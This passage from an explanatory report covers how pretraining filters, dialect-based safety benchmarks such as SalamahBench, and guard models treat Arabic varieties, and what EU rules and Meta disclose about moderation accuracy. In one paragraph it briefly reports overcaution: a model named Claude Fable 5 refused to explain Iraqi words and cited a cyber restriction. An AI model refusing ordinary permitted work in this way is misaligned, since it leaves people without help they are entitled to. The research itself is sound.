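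Asking a model the same question in several varieties of Arabic helps show why it fails. If it answers correctly in MSA but not in Moroccan Arabic, it probably learned the fact but has trouble with the dialect. If it fails in every variety and in English, it probably never learned the fact. DialectalArabicMMLU allows this comparison, but testers would have to write their own questions about mourning customs or local politics.

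A test of wrongful refusal needs harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Abdelnasser and colleagues describe an Arabic safety dataset that includes such questions, made by rewriting harmful prompts, but they left those questions out of SalamahBench. Counting refusals automatically is also unreliable, since the program they used matched human judgments on only 72.6% of answers.

If the training corpus is public, a researcher can search it. For example, they could find 1,000 Syrian forum pages and 1,000 Syrian news pages in Common Crawl, then check how many of each are in the corpus. If 300 forum pages and 800 news pages are there, some step in the pipeline treated them differently. Pages missing from Common Crawl would suggest a different cause, such as a platform deleting posts or a website blocking crawlers.

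None of these tests shows that a filter caused a gap in the model. The missing text may never have been online, or the developer may have included it and then trained the model to avoid the subject. When Claude Fable 5 refused to explain Iraqi words, the stated reason was a cyber restriction, which suggests a safeguard added later rather than missing Iraqi text. A pretraining filter is a more plausible explanation if the developer's records show that a lot of the same kind of text was removed, and more plausible still if a pair of small models shows the same gap.

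### SalamahBench by dialect and category

SalamahBench, released in March 2026 and revised in September, is the most detailed test of how an Arabic speaker's dialect affects a model's safety. Abdelnasser and colleagues gave four models the same harmful prompts in MSA and five dialects. A guard model, a classifier for harmful text, then labeled the answers. The table shows the share labeled unsafe or debatable, averaged over 11 categories of harm.

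| Model | MSA | Lowest of the five dialects | Highest of the five dialects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 | 1.3% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 26.6% |

Three of the four models were less safe in dialect on average. ALLaM's average change was small enough to be due to chance. Qwen, a general multilingual model, was the safest in MSA, but its rate of unsafe responses at least doubled in every dialect.

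The rates for some categories changed more than these averages. ALLaM gave unsafe or debatable answers to 22.9% of the prompts about copyright and other intellectual property in MSA, and to 40.4% in Moroccan. Its rate for prompts about weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% in MSA to an average of 11.4% in dialect, while Karnak's rose from 42.9% to as much as 59.3% in Lebanese. For hate speech, none of the three Arabic-centred models' rates changed by more than about two percentage points in any dialect.

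Translation may explain some of the differences. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced nearly all the dialect versions, and native speakers checked a sample of only 120, all in Egyptian. Even if all the differences are real, they could come from safety training done mostly in MSA, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining filters.

The benchmark also tested the guard models, a kind of program that developers can also use to filter training text. Two people labelled each of 1,440 answers, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 610 answers unsafe and 830 acceptable. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

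| Guard model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 3% |

PolyGuard's accuracy of 59% is barely better than the 57.6% that a program would get by calling every answer safe. Qwen3Guard caught far more unsafe answers but also flagged nearly one in five acceptable ones. It wrongly flagged 22 of 78 answers to hate-speech prompts. Recall and false positive rates would probably both be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many answers that at least one guard had flagged.

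The choice of guard model can reverse a conclusion about which model is safest. Among the three Arabic-centred models, Fanar, ALLaM and Karnak, Qwen3Guard rated Karnak the least safe and PolyGuard rated it the safest. The three models were no better as judges, agreeing with people between 47% and 59% of the time when they sorted the answers into four classes.

Even Qwen3Guard's result doesn't show how well it reads dialect. The models answered in Modern Standard Arabic 98.5% of the time, whatever variety the prompt used, so the people checking the guards saw only 22 dialect answers.

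### What outsiders can learn about filters

Open projects vary in what they disclose. The *Jais 3* report gives removal rates and describes specific faults, which is enough to warn other developers but doesn't let them check the removed text. The mC4 developers published only the Arabic pages that passed their filters. The FineWeb2 developers also publish the pages their filters removed, so an outsider could read the rejected Arabic text, or train one model on the corpus with that text and another without it.

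Closed developers usually describe their filters only in general terms, and European law will do little to change this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, calls for a general description of measures to remove illegal content, which might include word lists or classifiers. It does not require developers to report how much acceptable text those measures removed. Nor do they need to mention a quality filter that discards dialect under that heading. The template also calls for a list of the most heavily scraped web domains, which could reveal that a major Arabic news site is missing, but not which pages a filter dropped from the sites that remain.

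### Accuracy figures for platforms

The EU asks more of social media companies. Under the Digital Services Act, they must report the accuracy of their automated moderation, as the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act* explains. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU report every six months. The templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) tie the accuracy figures to Article 42(2)(c) of the Act, which requires a separate figure for each official language of the member states.

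Those languages include Maltese, which descends from Arabic and has about half a million speakers, but not Arabic itself. A platform therefore has to report how accurate its software is in Maltese but not in Arabic, even when people post in Arabic from Paris or Berlin. A company could report its accuracy in Arabic voluntarily.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to use the common template, which cover the second half of 2025. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness in the reports of all eight platforms they studied. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

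The researchers compared the reports with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions in a public EU database and found that some platforms had given conflicting information in the two. X submitted almost no records for the first 56 days, and half of its records arrived more than 30 days after the decision. The records describe each decision but do not include the post, so an outsider cannot check whether a removed Arabic post broke a rule.

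Meta has had an internal accuracy measure for Arabic. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) describes a score called "policy precision", for which human experts graded how well decisions by moderators and software followed Meta's rules. The score covered Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, among other languages. According to the documents, scoring some Hebrew decisions was "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". The former employee who supplied the documents said that Meta lacked reviewers who knew Hebrew and that it checked Hebrew decisions only occasionally.

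Meta replied that it had "multiple systems in place" to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers. This is compatible with the documents, which show only that Hebrew lacked this particular score. More checking in Arabic should, if anything, help Meta find its mistakes there, although the former employee thought the difference could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic. The documents are more useful as evidence that Meta could calculate an accuracy score for Arabic and chose not to publish it. Because the score measured decisions against Meta's own rules, it could not show whether a rule was bad.

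In December 2025 Meta published a global precision figure for the first time. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which is consistent with the precision figures because it removes less than 1% of what people post. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

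SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that an earlier fall in Meta's mistakes happened partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Raising a classifier's threshold would have the same effect.

Readers can infer little about Arabic from a global precision figure. If 5% of removals were in Arabic and half of those were mistakes, overall precision could still be 91% if precision in other languages was about 93%. Meta samples posts in several languages and combines them into one estimate (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). It already measures precision separately for each type of violation when it counts mistaken removals (Meta, *False Positive Volume*, 2025), and it could do the same for each language if it labelled enough posts.

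### Meta's progress on the Oversight Board's requests

The Oversight Board has asked Meta for several of the missing figures. Meta reported where four relevant recommendations stood at the end of 2025.

| What the Board asked Meta to do | Status |
|---|---|
| Publish accuracy audits of hate-speech enforcement that people can compare across languages or regions | In progress |
| Assess accuracy on veiled threats every year, including how often political speech is wrongly flagged | Meta is studying whether this is feasible |
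| Check whether the training data for a video classifier covers enough languages, dialects and conflicts | Complete, with further details shared only with the Board |
| Limit how long wrongly listed items stay in its matching banks | Complete, though only partly adopted |

On the first request, Meta said it had launched an early version of a new system for measuring precision and the work of its reviewers. It promised to share performance data with the Board as the system matured, but did not commit to a date for publishing results by language. On the second, it objected that accuracy is hard to assess because veiled threats depend on regional and historical context. But that dependence also makes mistakes more likely, which is a reason to measure them.

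The change to the matching banks could prevent errors. Meta now pauses enforcement when a listed item suddenly matches a large number of posts. If nobody reviews the item in time, the pause becomes permanent. The documents The Guardian saw in 2024 described no process for removing listed items after a policy decision made them acceptable. Meta disputed this at the time.

Meta is also auditing its slur lists, the kind of list that contained *zamel*. It has asked partner organisations in high-risk countries which terms to add and plans to consult them about contested terms. To reduce over-enforcement, it would also need to ask which terms to remove.

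### The minimum that outsiders would need

Different tests require different disclosures.

| Test | What the company would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Run matched sentences through a filter | The filter, or a service that returns its decisions, with the threshold used in training |
| Compare removal rates | The number of documents entering and leaving each step, by language, variety and source |
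| Read what the filter removed | Random samples of removed and kept documents |
| Train a pair of small models | A list of the documents before and after the filter, with enough detail to retrieve them |
| Estimate a platform's error rate in Arabic | Arabic precision with its sample size, and the numbers of Arabic posts removed and published |

The figures in the last row are enough to calculate the share of acceptable posts that were wrongly removed. For example, if a platform removed one million of 500 million Arabic posts with a precision of 75%, it wrongly removed 250,000, or about 0.05% of the acceptable posts. Separate figures for each dialect would show whether those mistakes fell mainly on speakers of one dialect.

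Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A list of documents removed for explaining how to make weapons would help anyone looking for such instructions, and abusers could use a published word list to avoid detection. Developers may also lack the right to redistribute web pages. For pages in Common Crawl, they could publish addresses and crawl dates instead of the text. They could also let vetted researchers examine the sensitive filters under supervision.

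These objections are much weaker for a rule about word length or a quality score that discards forum posts. Publishing how many Moroccan pages went into such a filter and how many passed it would not help anyone build a weapon, and it would reveal little about the developer's methods.
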